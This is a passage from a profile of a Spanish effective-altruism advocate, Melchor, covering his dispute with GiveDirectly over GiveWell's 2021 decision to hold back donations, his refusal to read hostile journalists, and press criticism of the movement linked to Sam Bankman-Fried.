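When GiveWell decided in 2021 to hold back some of that year's donations, Melchor defended it and attacked GiveDirectly's reasoning. GiveDirectly had complained that GiveWell was optimising 0.1% of American charitable giving in isolation, when increasing and improving the other 99.9% would do far more good than asking donors to wait for "silver bullets". Melchor found this confusing, because if GiveWell influences only a tiny fraction of giving, its announcement can hardly persuade everyone else to hold on to their money. GiveWell also hadn't told anyone to wait, and was still asking for donations to its main fund, which made grants every quarter.

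He is right that GiveWell hadn't asked donors to stop. GiveDirectly's worry is still partly valid, because an evaluator can influence people who never donate through it, and they could easily misread the message that "the experts are saving their money". The dispute was about timing, and Melchor doesn't object to cash as a form of aid. In 2026 he was still defending it against the fear that poor people will spend the money on alcohol, which studies in several countries contradict.

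### Critics in the press

Melchor has been much less patient with hostile journalists. In 2025 he said that MacAskill's name comes up in Spain mostly in the work of "a couple of hatchet-job-specialized journalists" who portray effective altruism as a crazy cult bent on destroying the world. He said he gained nothing from reading them and had stopped. He didn't name them, so readers can't check his description against their articles.

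The wider criticism in Spanish is easier to find and more reasonable than that caricature. In *La tentación del altruismo*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, Civico (2026) argues that altruism can be a front for greed. The column was prompted by *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about Sam Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison. Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of earning to give until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 and a US jury convicted him of fraud. Critics can fairly say that people have a ready excuse for taking money if they are sure they would do more good with it than its owners would, and that a movement that celebrates rich donors has reasons not to ask where the money came from. Deusto's use of Gates and Musk to sell MacAskill's book can only have strengthened the association with billionaires.

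Little of this applies to Melchor's case for giving. He asks people with ordinary jobs to give part of their income to charities that distribute bed nets and vitamins, which doesn't depend on trusting a billionaire or on theories about the far future. But he got his ideas and some of his funding from the same movement, so readers who have heard only about Bankman-Fried will want an answer, and Melchor doesn't give them one by declining to read the critics.

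In about 2021, before FTX collapsed, Melchor urged local groups to keep the name "effective altruism". He argued that consistent use builds a brand, and that people who worry about reputational risk tend to forget what they lose by being cautious. His own foundation and book have different names, "effective help" and "rational altruism", which may now spare him some conversations about reputational risk.
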